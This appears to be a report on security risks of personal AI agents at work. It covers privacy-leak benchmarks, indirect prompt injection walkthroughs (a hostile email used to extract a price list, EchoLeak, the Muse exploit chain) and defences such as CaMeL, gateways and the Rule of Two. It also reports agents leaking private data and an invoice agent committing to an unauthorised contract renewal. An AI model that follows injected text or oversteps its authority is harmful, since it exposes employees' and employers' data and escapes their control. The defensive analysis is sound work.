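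*CIMemories*, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave language models more than 100 personal facts about each of several invented users and set them tasks such as writing to an employer or a doctor. Each fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. The worst model disclosed up to 69 percent of the facts where they didn't belong. OpenAI's GPT-5 inappropriately disclosed 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times.

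The rise matters more for agents than the worst score, because a model that almost never leaks data in a single answer can still leak a good deal over a few months of daily reports. A test with one try per task would miss this. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the current models in Muse, Dots or Grok Bot make such mistakes.

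Newer tests come closer to what agents do. *Capable but Careless* (June 2026) puts agents that operate a computer much as a person would into artificial workspaces and checks whether they disclose specific personal information to the wrong recipient. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the paper cautions against reading its leakage rates as estimates of harm in real use. It also notes that organisations and cultures disagree about what is appropriate. An employer would have to rewrite the scenarios with its own rules before using the test to choose an agent.

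*HEAMS* (November 2026) is a suite of tests for agents' memory systems. Its privacy test fills the memory with information about a person, then sets a task with a particular recipient and purpose. Three language models judge whether the answer leaks anything and whether it is helpful. Another score measures how much of the permitted information the answer includes. Without that score, an agent could get a perfect mark for privacy by never disclosing anything.

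An agent could also reveal something that nobody told it. If it sees weekly hospital appointments in an employee's private calendar and a handover plan in her work mailbox, it might infer that she is planning medical leave and mention it before she has told her manager. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden privacy risks that build up across an agent's sessions.

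All these tests use artificial data, so they can't show how often a personal agent sends real work data to the wrong place. The vendors could count such cases but haven't published figures.

### Choosing connections by audience

In a safer design, the agent's software would decide what the model can see before the model starts writing. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such a boundary, based on who will receive the answer and independent of the model. If the reply is going to a company channel, the software would leave private memories out of the text it gives the model. The model then couldn't leak those memories, even if it misunderstood the request. It could still choose the wrong audience, as Mac's agent did, unless the software also limited where replies could go.

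According to Anthropic's *Security and data*, Claude uses accounts set up by an administrator when it works in a shared Slack channel, and the employee's personal connections when it works in a direct message. A personal bank connection should therefore be out of reach in the company channel. Anthropic also limits what working files can carry over between sessions of its agent Cowork. *Use Cowork safely* describes a temporary cloud environment that Anthropic creates for one session and removes afterwards.

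SpaceXSI's shared Team Bots only partly separate users' data. According to *Team Bots* (2026), each colleague has separate context and memories, but any files, apps and secrets that the owner adds to the Bot can be used in every colleague's chat. An owner who adds a private folder therefore shares its contents with the team.

These designs mainly help employers that supply the agent. An employee who wants one assistant for both work and personal life has a reason to avoid them, because separating the data makes the assistant worse at planning across the two. Two agents are probably the most realistic compromise, if they run under separate accounts and the work agent can share simple facts, such as when the employee is busy, without the details.

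### AI settings on managed phones

Phone makers now let employers restrict AI assistants on managed devices. Since late 2024, Apple has let employers stop its assistant features from sending requests to external AI services such as ChatGPT. Another setting limits ChatGPT to one named workspace, so employees can use the company's account but not their own. Employers can also switch off features such as writing help and email summaries. In 2012, IBM had only a cruder option and turned off Siri altogether. Many of Apple's AI restrictions work only on "supervised" iPhones, which in practice usually belong to the employer, so they don't apply to most employees' own phones.

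Google's controls work better on personally owned phones, because they can apply to the work profile alone. Microsoft's app protection rules add a similar control inside its own apps. The settings cover some ways for an AI system to get work data from a phone, but not the ones that hosted agents mainly use:

| How the AI system gets the data | What the employer can set on the phone |
|---|---|
| Apple's assistant passes a request to ChatGPT | Block external services, or allow one workspace |
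| An Android assistant reads the screen of a work app | Block it for the work profile or the app |
| An Android assistant uses functions that a work app offers | Block all assistants, or only those in the personal profile |
| A personal Android app reads notifications from work apps | Allow only named apps to read them |
| A hosted agent reads the mailbox through an OAuth grant | Nothing |
| An agent on a home computer opens work mail in a browser | Nothing |
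| The employee photographs the screen and gives the agent the picture | Nothing |

An easily overlooked Android setting normally lets personal apps with permission to read notifications see those from the work profile too. If an employee gives her agent's app that permission, the app may receive the first lines of every work message, even though it can't open the work mailbox.

For a hosted agent, the employer has to look for controls in the mail service or in the agent's own product, and the product may not offer many. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) reports that administrators on Cursor's ordinary Teams plan can't switch Grok Bot off, and that only Enterprise customers get enforced review and audit logs.

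Agents have also made photographs of the screen a bigger problem. Retyping 20 photographed pages of customer records used to take an afternoon, which gave some protection. An employee can now give the photographs to her agent and get a searchable spreadsheet within minutes.

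## Prompt injection across trust boundaries

Shane Mac's agent posted his bank report in the company Slack by mistake. An outsider can cause the same kind of leak on purpose through prompt injection. The security company Tenable calls prompt injection indirect when the instructions come from an outside source, such as a document or a website. The indirect form matters most for an agent connected to a work mailbox, because anyone who knows the address can email it.

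### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives the vendor's rules, the employee's request and the fetched email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The surrounding software separates them with markers, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens a tool's result, but these markers are also tokens. In training, the model learns to give more weight to the text after some markers than after others. This is only a tendency, so a sentence in an email can still influence the next word as strongly as the employee's request does.

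Database programmers once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website would paste a visitor's name into a database command, and a visitor who typed part of a command instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the name, so the name can't become part of the command. A language model has no equivalent step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

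Even if all data were perfectly marked as data, an agent would still have to judge who is entitled to ask. An employee who tells her agent to deal with her email wants it to act on what other people have written. If a colleague asks for last month's figures, the agent should find them and reply, but a stranger could ask for the same figures in the same words.

Training has made models much better at ignoring crude prompt injections, such as a line telling them to forget their previous instructions, but a careful attacker writes text that looks like a normal part of the work.

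### From an outsider's email to the work files and out

A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parties that do not trust each other equally. Suppose an employee of an engineering firm has connected a hosted agent to her work mailbox and work files, and it summarises her new email every morning. An outsider wants the firm's price list. The attack could go like this:

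1. The outsider sends the employee what looks like a routine enquiry. Further down, a paragraph asks any assistant handling the message to find the current price list and include it in the reply. The email crosses from the internet into the company's mail system. The company's filter checks for malware and dangerous links, and this email has neither.
2. The agent fetches the morning's email with its OAuth grant. The text crosses from the company's mail provider to the agent vendor's computer, as the employee allowed when she connected the agent.
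3. The vendor's software places the email in front of the model, in the same sequence as the employee's request. The outsider's words have now crossed from material the agent should summarise to instructions it may follow.
4. The model writes a call that searches the employee's files for the price list. This call crosses from the vendor's computer back into the company. It carries a valid token, so the file service returns the document.
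5. The model writes a reply containing the prices, and the software sends it from the employee's address. The data crosses from the company to the outsider.

Most crossings of these trust boundaries are ordinary business. Strangers email the company every day, and the employee's agent is supposed to read her mail and open her files. The failure occurs when the agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction, and it happens on a computer the employer can't inspect.

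Many agents ask before they send an email, which would give the employee a chance to stop the reply. But she would have to read the draft closely, and she might be approving ten others that morning. An attacker would probably look for a way to get the prices out without her approval.

### From a private inbox into company systems

The attack also works in the other direction. The same employee might connect her private mailbox to the agent so it can handle deliveries and school letters. An outsider who finds her private address, perhaps in an old data leak, can then write to the agent without sending anything to her employer.

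A hostile email reaches an employee's private mailbox, which her employer does not filter. Her AI agent reads it on the agent vendor's computer and then acts inside the company with her work permissions. It might change a supplier's bank details, or post a link in Slack that colleagues open because it appears to come from her. The employer's logs would record the change or the post, but the email that caused it would be in a mailbox the employer has no right to search.

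A work container on a phone was meant to keep private and work data apart. When an employee's agent has access to both, an employer that scans every incoming work email may still be exposed to prompt injection through the employee's private mailbox and anything else the agent reads in the employee's private life, such as shopping sites and group chats.

### The three conditions for theft

An outsider can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from people its owner has no reason to trust, and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though the agent can still make mistakes.

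Permission to read email meets two of the conditions at once, because a mailbox holds private data and anyone who has the email address can send messages to it. Google's gmail.readonly permission is therefore riskier than it sounds. An agent with only that permission would have no way to send the data out. But Muse and Grok Bot also browse the web, and opening a web page can be enough to send data. If an agent put a price in the web address of a page on the outsider's site and opened it, the site's server would record the address, including the price.

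Anthropic has tried to prevent this kind of leak in Claude's ordinary chat. Claude's tool for opening pages accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. It therefore rejects an address that an attacker tells the model to assemble, however persuasive the attacker's text is. Willison reports that Ayush Paul still found a flaw in the design and tricked Claude into leaking private information.

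Some ways of leaking data look like ordinary office work. In a test by Columbus, Muse took nine seconds to add a row to a Google Sheet. The sheet belonged to a private test account, but if an outsider could open a sheet an agent writes to, the agent could pass data out without sending a message or visiting an unfamiliar site.

Sabotage requires fewer agent capabilities than data theft because the agent doesn't have to send any data to the attacker. An attacker can get an agent to change a supplier's bank details, for example, if the agent reads untrusted text and has permission to make the change. An employer that blocks every way for the agent to send data out would still have to worry about what it can alter.

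### Malicious apps and the confused deputy

A malicious phone app couldn't do anything until somebody installed it, usually from a store whose owner had checked it. The phone's operating system then ran it in a sandbox that kept it out of other apps' files, and it had to ask for access to the microphone or contacts. Prompt injection avoids both obstacles because the attacker sends only text, and the agent that acts on the text is one the employee chose and has already given access. A sandbox around the agent can limit what it does to the machine it runs on, but not which work files it requests through the access the employee gave it.

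Attackers can sometimes take over a phone by sending it a message, too. In 2021, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that users of the Pegasus spyware could do this to an iPhone without the owner touching anything. Apple fixed the programming error behind that attack with an update. A vendor can make prompt injection rarer but can't remove it with one update, because it exploits a model's intended function of following written requests.

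A closer precedent is the "confused deputy", which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. His example came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a protected directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

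The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine that it should use the customer's rights for this task and its own for the statistics. Similarly, the outsider can't open the price list, but the employee's personal agent can, and it uses the employee's authority to carry out the outsider's request.

Hardy's remedy was to make the customer give the compiler both a file's name and the right to write to it. The compiler would then have used only that right to write the debugging output, and the customer had no right to write to the billing file. This is harder to do with an agent, because the text of an email doesn't show what its author is allowed to do. Software outside the model can record those permissions, but the model can't be relied on to follow them.

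In June 2026 attackers hijacked Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's AI support assistant. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems, treats this as a clear case of a confused deputy. By its account, the attackers disguised their location, used prompt injection to make the assistant act on the accounts and so bypass two-factor authentication, and passed the face check with an AI-generated animation. These attackers had to interact with the assistant directly, but someone attacking a personal agent only has to send its owner a message that the agent will read.

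### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is usually treated as the first well-documented case in a workplace product. Researchers had shown attacks on Slack's and Microsoft's assistants in 2024, but those needed the victim to click something. The startup Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June. Copilot is a company agent, not a tool that employees brought in themselves.

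Copilot answers questions by first searching the employee's mail and documents for relevant passages. EchoLeak used this search:

1. The attacker sent the employee an email with hidden aims but an ordinary tone. Its instructions seemed to address the human reader and never mentioned AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about her work. The email covered many topics, so Copilot's search was likely to pick up part of it along with the company's own documents.
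3. Following the attacker's text, Copilot took sensitive information from those documents and wrote it into the address of an image. It used a form of link that Microsoft's link filter didn't recognise.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would normally have refused an unknown site, but the address went through a Microsoft service on the approved list, and that service passed the request to the attacker's server.

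The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak met all three conditions: Copilot could read company files, an outsider's email entered the same search, and an image address carried the data out. Microsoft had a filter at each stage, and the researchers bypassed each one. If the same weakness had been in an employee's personal agent, the employer would have depended on a vendor with which it had no contract, and nobody would have been obliged to tell the employer about the flaw.

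### The attacks on Muse

Meta expected attacks on Muse from the start. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) said at the launch that the agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads". Meta also offered outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user. The size of the reward suggests that Meta thought such attacks were possible but hard.

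On 20 November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take private conversations from Muse, as The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports. Muse runs in a container, a closed-off part of the user's virtual machine. The stored credentials and the Sentinel, which has to approve outgoing traffic, are on the same machine but outside the container. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, describes three flaws that NebuSec used in turn:

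1. Muse uses the Chromium browser for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. A flaw in the browser let the malicious page run its own code inside the container during the export.
2. The Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests. The code could therefore send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and no approval request appeared. The researchers could also alter both.
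3. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let the researchers break out of the container and take full control of the virtual machine. They could then reach the stored credentials, the saved files and the Sentinel itself.

The researchers did not get into other users' machines or the underlying server. NebuSec says that Meta's Muse team fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when the attack became known. The attack was a laboratory demonstration that involved no real users. NebuSec's account doesn't establish whether anyone else had used the flaws earlier.

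The page gained access by exploiting a programming error in a browser, as malicious pages have done for decades. This was not strictly prompt injection, because it did not depend on the model following instructions in the page. In that respect it resembles the Pegasus attack more than EchoLeak. But an attacker would still have to get Muse to open the page, and a plausible request in an email might be enough. Cornelißen concludes that every tool an agent uses to open web pages, documents or email needs patching like a normal browser.

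NebuSec also said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. But Sentinel let private conversations through, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the design itself was at fault. Either way, an employee's work credentials were on the same machine as the software the attackers took over. Meta could repair the machine, but only the employer could have cancelled the work tokens, and it might not have known they were there.

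In September, the researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware could redirect a user's dictation by changing a hidden setting in Muse's Mac app, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting* (2026). The malware could then add instructions that Muse trusted, or capture a token that gave control of the account. In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them. Meta removed the setting within a day and, as Columbus reports, called the problem a local flaw, not a remote one. Wardle replied that an attacker could trick a user into pasting in the necessary command. This attack is closer to the old phone threat, since hostile code has to run on the device first.

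A few days later, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, described another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher found it through Meta's reward programme, and Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

The one Muse problem known to have exposed company material came from its sharing feature, not from malware or injected instructions. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in October researchers were able to open 6,800 conversations that users had shared, some of which contained internal company documents. Meta suspended the feature. So far, Muse's record looks much like that of the apps built with Grok, where a carelessly designed sharing feature exposed more real data than any attack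 on the model did.

### How often attacks succeed

The success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many tries the attacker gets. Figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much, as VentureBeat reports:

| What the agent was doing | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
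| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

A vendor could accurately describe the same model as completely resistant to prompt injection or as failing more than half the time. The computer-use figures are more relevant to personal agents, because agents such as Grok Bot work in a similar way. Even with the safeguards, an attacker with 200 tries succeeded more often than not, so they helped less than an employer might hope.

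Opus 4.6 is several models old. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result up to then, in June 2026, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The trend is towards more resistance, but a ranking or a comparison with the previous model doesn't give an employer a failure rate. These results also cover only Claude. Muse runs on a model that Meta trained itself, so its failure rate could be higher or lower.

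An attacker's ability to adapt matters as much as the number of tries. A fixed test uses a list of known attacks, which a vendor can train against, while an adaptive attacker rewrites the text after seeing the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

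Newer models are harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which studied only jailbreaks, not prompt injection, found that three recent Claude models stopped nearly all fixed disguises. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over several rounds.

An employer comparing agents should ask for the success rate of prompt injection attacks after many adaptive attempts on the complete product with its normal safeguards. A low rate for single attempts from a fixed list is little evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker.

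### What a small failure rate adds up to

A failure rate of 1 percent sounds low, but an attacker can send many messages. If each hostile message succeeds with probability p, and the messages are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n messages is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent and 200 messages, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13 percent. The attacker therefore has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same formula gives:

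| Success rate per hostile message | 20 messages | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

Cutting the success rate of attacks to a tenth lets the agent handle ten times as many hostile messages for about the same risk. That is a real improvement, but an attacker can often send ten times as many messages at very little cost. A single mass mailing can reach 200 employees who all have agents, even though any one of them may never receive 200 attacks.

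The messages in a mass mailing probably don't succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 1 percent average means that one wording in a hundred always works on a particular agent and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it to 200 employees with that agent has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on all 200 and otherwise fails on all of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. The average number of successes is two in both cases, but most employers would find it much easier to recover from two stolen mailboxes than from 200.

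The results for Opus 4.6 also don't fit the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attack on computer use had a 17.8 percent chance of success regardless of earlier failures, the attacker's overall chance would have passed 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt, and success would have been nearly certain long before the 200th. The most likely explanation is that some test tasks were easy to attack and others were very hard, so repeating a failed attack often didn't help. The formula can therefore overstate the risk when an attacker keeps trying similar attacks.

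It can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time. An outsider who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no reply to learn from. But Muse is free for most uses, so the outsider can easily open an account, connect a mailbox full of invented messages, and try different wordings until one works. The first hostile email that an employee's agent reads may therefore have been refined through many earlier attempts.

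## Access rules enforced outside the agent

An employer can control how its own mail and file services respond to an agent's requests, even though it can't stop outsiders from writing hostile emails or repair the model that reads them. Similarly, employers couldn't guarantee that an employee's own phone was secure, so they had each service control what the phone could reach.

### Conditional access and attestation

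Conditional access is a rule by which a service admits a login only if the user, the device and the circumstances meet set conditions. For work mail on a personal phone, it works roughly as follows:

1. The employee opens her work mail, and the mail service sends her to the employer's login system.
2. The login system checks her password and second factor.
3. It looks up the phone in the device management records, which show whether the phone is enrolled and encrypted and which operating system version it runs.
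4. It considers the circumstances. 9to5Mac lists location, time and connectivity among the usual signals.
5. It applies the employer's rule. An enrolled, up-to-date phone might get full access, and an unknown one only webmail without downloads.
6. If the phone passes, the login system issues a token, and it can repeat the checks when the token expires.

Step 3 is the weak point because most of those records come from the phone itself. An attacker who controls the operating system can make the phone report that nothing is wrong. Even a serial number used to be weak evidence of a device's identity. *Managed Device Attestation for Apple devices* describes how administrators often gave virtual machines the serial numbers of known Macs to test enrolment, and an attacker could have done the same.

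Apple responded in 2022 with Managed Device Attestation. An attestation is a signed statement of fact, in this case signed by Apple. Recent iPhones contain a Secure Enclave, a security processor that can hold a private key that never leaves the phone. According to AppleInsider's *How to use Apple Managed Device Attestation to secure networks*, a company server asks for proof, the phone contacts the management server, and Apple's servers verify the phone through its Secure Enclave. Apple says the result can show that the device is genuine, which device it is and that the employer manages it. The employer still has to trust the Secure Enclave and Apple's servers, as an Apple talk reproduced by Nonstrict points out, but no longer has to trust the rest of the phone.

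### What an agent could attest

An agent's vendor could supply similar proof. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends building an agent's identity from several parts, including a list of its software, an identity for the running copy and an identifier for the task. An employer could use such evidence to check three things:

- **The software version.** The mail service could refuse a copy of Muse that lacked the fix for a known browser flaw.
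- **The vendor.** The employer could admit only agents from companies with which it has a contract.
- **The connected tools.** A list of these would show whether the agent can also open web pages or read a private mailbox, and so how an attacker might get instructions in or data out. It might also tell the employer more about the employee's private life than she would like.

An agent's version, vendor and tools don't show what text it has just read. Malware usually changes the software on a phone, so a software check may reveal it, but prompt injection leaves the agent's software unchanged. An agent that passes a check at 9:00 may be following an outsider's instructions at 9:01, after reading one email, and would still pass the same check.

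A vendor could sign a record of everything the agent had read, but the mail service would then have to detect any attacks in it, which no filter does reliably. Recording where each piece of text came from is easier, and the strictest designs depend on such a record.

### Narrow and short-lived permissions

The engineering firm's mail assistant is a useful test for each design because it reads outside mail, searches company files and can send replies. Suppose it receives two emails, one from the outsider who wants the confidential price list and one from a genuine customer who wants a quote.

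The simplest protection is to give the agent less access. OpenAI advises against long-lived credentials such as passwords and API keys. It describes a system in which each request from an employee creates a task token tied to that employee and to the running agent. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one kind of action.

The firm could limit the assistant to reading new messages, searching the brochure folder and replying to the sender. The file service would then refuse to release the price list, even if the hostile email led the assistant to request it. Without the price list, the assistant couldn't prepare the customer's quote, so the employee would have to write it herself.

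Short token lifetimes help mainly when tokens are stolen, as in the Vercel breach. They do little against prompt injection, because an attack can finish within seconds of the agent reading the malicious email, before even a ten-minute token expires. Mail permissions such as Gmail's are too broad to enforce these limits, so the employer has to put its own software between the agent and the mail service.

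### A gateway that checks each call

A tool-call gateway is a server through which all of an agent's requests to company systems must pass. The gateway can hold the credentials so the agent never receives them. For each call, the gateway checks the agent, the task, the tool and the details of the call, then forwards it, refuses it or refers it to a person for a decision.

This works well for actions that are plainly outside the job. If the hostile email told the mail assistant to delete files, the gateway would block the deletion because the assistant's job doesn't include deleting anything. The theft of the price list is harder to catch. The assistant searches the company files, as it does all day, and then replies to someone who has just written in. Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they leak the price list. The gateway could scan the reply for prices, but a summary can get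 past such a scan, as it can with other data loss prevention.

OpenAI gives an example in which an agent passes every individual check but still exceeds its authority, with no attacker involved. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. To prevent this, a gateway would need a rule about new commitments as well as a spending limit, and somebody would have to think of that rule in advance.

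Gateways also need upkeep. An update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, so OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with combinations directly. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
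- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, either through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft to cover sabotage, because property C includes making changes as well as sending data out.

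The mail assistant has all three properties, so the firm would have to restrict one:

| Property the firm restricts | What the assistant may still do | The hostile email | The customer's quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Handle mail from approved senders only | Never reaches the model | Works if the customer is on the list |
| B: private data | Answer without searching company files | Finds nothing worth stealing | Fails |
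| C: external communication | Draft replies for the employee to approve | Fails if she notices the prices | Works after approval |

Each choice can fail. An attacker may have taken over an approved customer's mailbox, and the employee may approve a draft without reading it. Meta acknowledges that people blindly confirm warnings and that the rule is hard to apply to agents that work in the background.

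Meta's own Muse, released ten months later, has all three properties. It seems to fit the rule only because it asks before sending an email and the Sentinel checks its other traffic. NebuSec's attack got past the Sentinel, so having an automatic check is not enough to satisfy the rule.

The rule is also coarse, because it depends on whether an agent can reach private data, not on whether the message it is about to send contains any. An assistant with access to private data needs the same supervision when it answers a stranger from a public brochure as when it attaches the price list.

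### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes that finer distinction. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans without seeing untrusted text and one that reads such text but has no tools. For the mail assistant, it would work like this:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request to answer product enquiries from the company files. It writes a short program: take each new email, identify the product, search the files for it, draft a reply and send it to the sender.
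2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever a step involves reading the email, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which returns only the product's name or a draft.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call and the tags, and allows or denies it.

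The hostile email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing it. But the email can still influence the values that pass through the program. It might get the second model to return "price list" as the product's name, so that the search finds the price list and the draft includes it. The tags are there to catch this. A text made from two sources may go only to people who are allowed to read both:

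readers of the reply = readers of the email ∩ readers of the price list

= {employee, outsider} ∩ {employee, sales team} = {employee}

The policy denies the call because the outsider is not a permitted reader. If the draft used only a public brochure, which anyone may read, the reply would go out without a prompt. The customer's quote would fail the same check as the stolen prices unless the firm had listed the customer as a reader of those prices.

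FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read untrusted text when necessary, but treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), FIDES lets an agent send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it before untrusted text could influence that decision. If an employee asks her agent to send the price list to a named customer, the agent could therefore do so without further approval.

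Flow rules can also prevent accidents. If Shane Mac's bank figures had carried a tag naming him as their only reader, a flow rule would have stopped his agent from posting them in a Slack channel his staff could read. But these rules don't prevent every embarrassing message. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), in *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward*, imagine an agent that mistakes an existing client for a new one and sends a welcome email full of the client's own confidential restructuring plans. The tags would let the email through because the client is entitled to read those plans.

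The guarantees depend on correct tags and policies. If someone marks the price list as public, CaMeL will send it to anyone who asks. *SPA* (2026) adds that systems with more detailed policies are only as secure as the rules written for each tool.

### Measured security and lost work

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent assigns work to others. Averaged over five models, CaMeL cut the success rate of prompt injections from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might still succeed. They also switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the result measures only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance.

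The remaining attacks succeeded where one agent passed work to another, even though each agent was secure by itself. The first agent put text from a website into its instructions for the second, whose planning model then treated the attacker's words as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. These results matter to Grok Bot's users because SpaceXAI promotes the Bots' ability to message each other and share context.

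The protection made the agents less useful. On a second benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to secure designs because the unprotected agent acts freely, whereas a careful employer would make it ask before every consequential action. When they allowed no human approvals, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking work. FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, completed 59.1 percent. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the applicable rules so that it can look for a permitted way to do the job.

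The most informative figures for an employer come from Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, published in November. Flowsh applies flow rules to an agent's command shell. It records which files a command reads and which sites it contacts, and holds back any file change or outgoing request that breaks the rules. Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They also tested attacks on the assumption that an attacker controls the model completely once it has read hostile text, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance. They compared Flowsh with sandboxes, which limit in advance what an agent can reach:

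| Protection | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With a person available to approve actions, Flowsh completed nearly as many tasks as the lax sandbox and requested approval far less often. Without a person, it completed about a third fewer. It completed every run of eight tasks in both conditions, but on the nine tasks that combined untrusted with confidential data, it completed 77.8 percent of runs with approvals and 22.2 percent without. A mail assistant that searches company files combines such data all day. Nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern agrees with the Rule of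 Two, which also calls for a person when an agent has all three properties.

### When sensitive labels spread

Strict flow rules can block more and more work over time. Once an agent has read a confidential file, everything it writes may count as confidential, even a reply about opening hours. Security researchers call this label creep. A personal agent with a long memory is especially prone to it.

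Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks to test whether arranging agents better could prevent it. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, and so did dividing the work among more agents. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If all the agents can talk to one another, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

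No arrangement prevented label creep completely, partly because the simulation had no way to lower a label once an agent had acquired it. In practice, somebody has to be able to declare a particular reply harmless.

PRUDENTIA requires fewer approvals because it lets a person vouch for a text instead of for each action. If a supplier's email lists ten jobs, an employee who has read the email can mark it as trusted, and the agent then does all ten without asking about each one. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks.

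### Approval fatigue

All these designs rely on a person for the difficult cases, and people are poor at judging which actions to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

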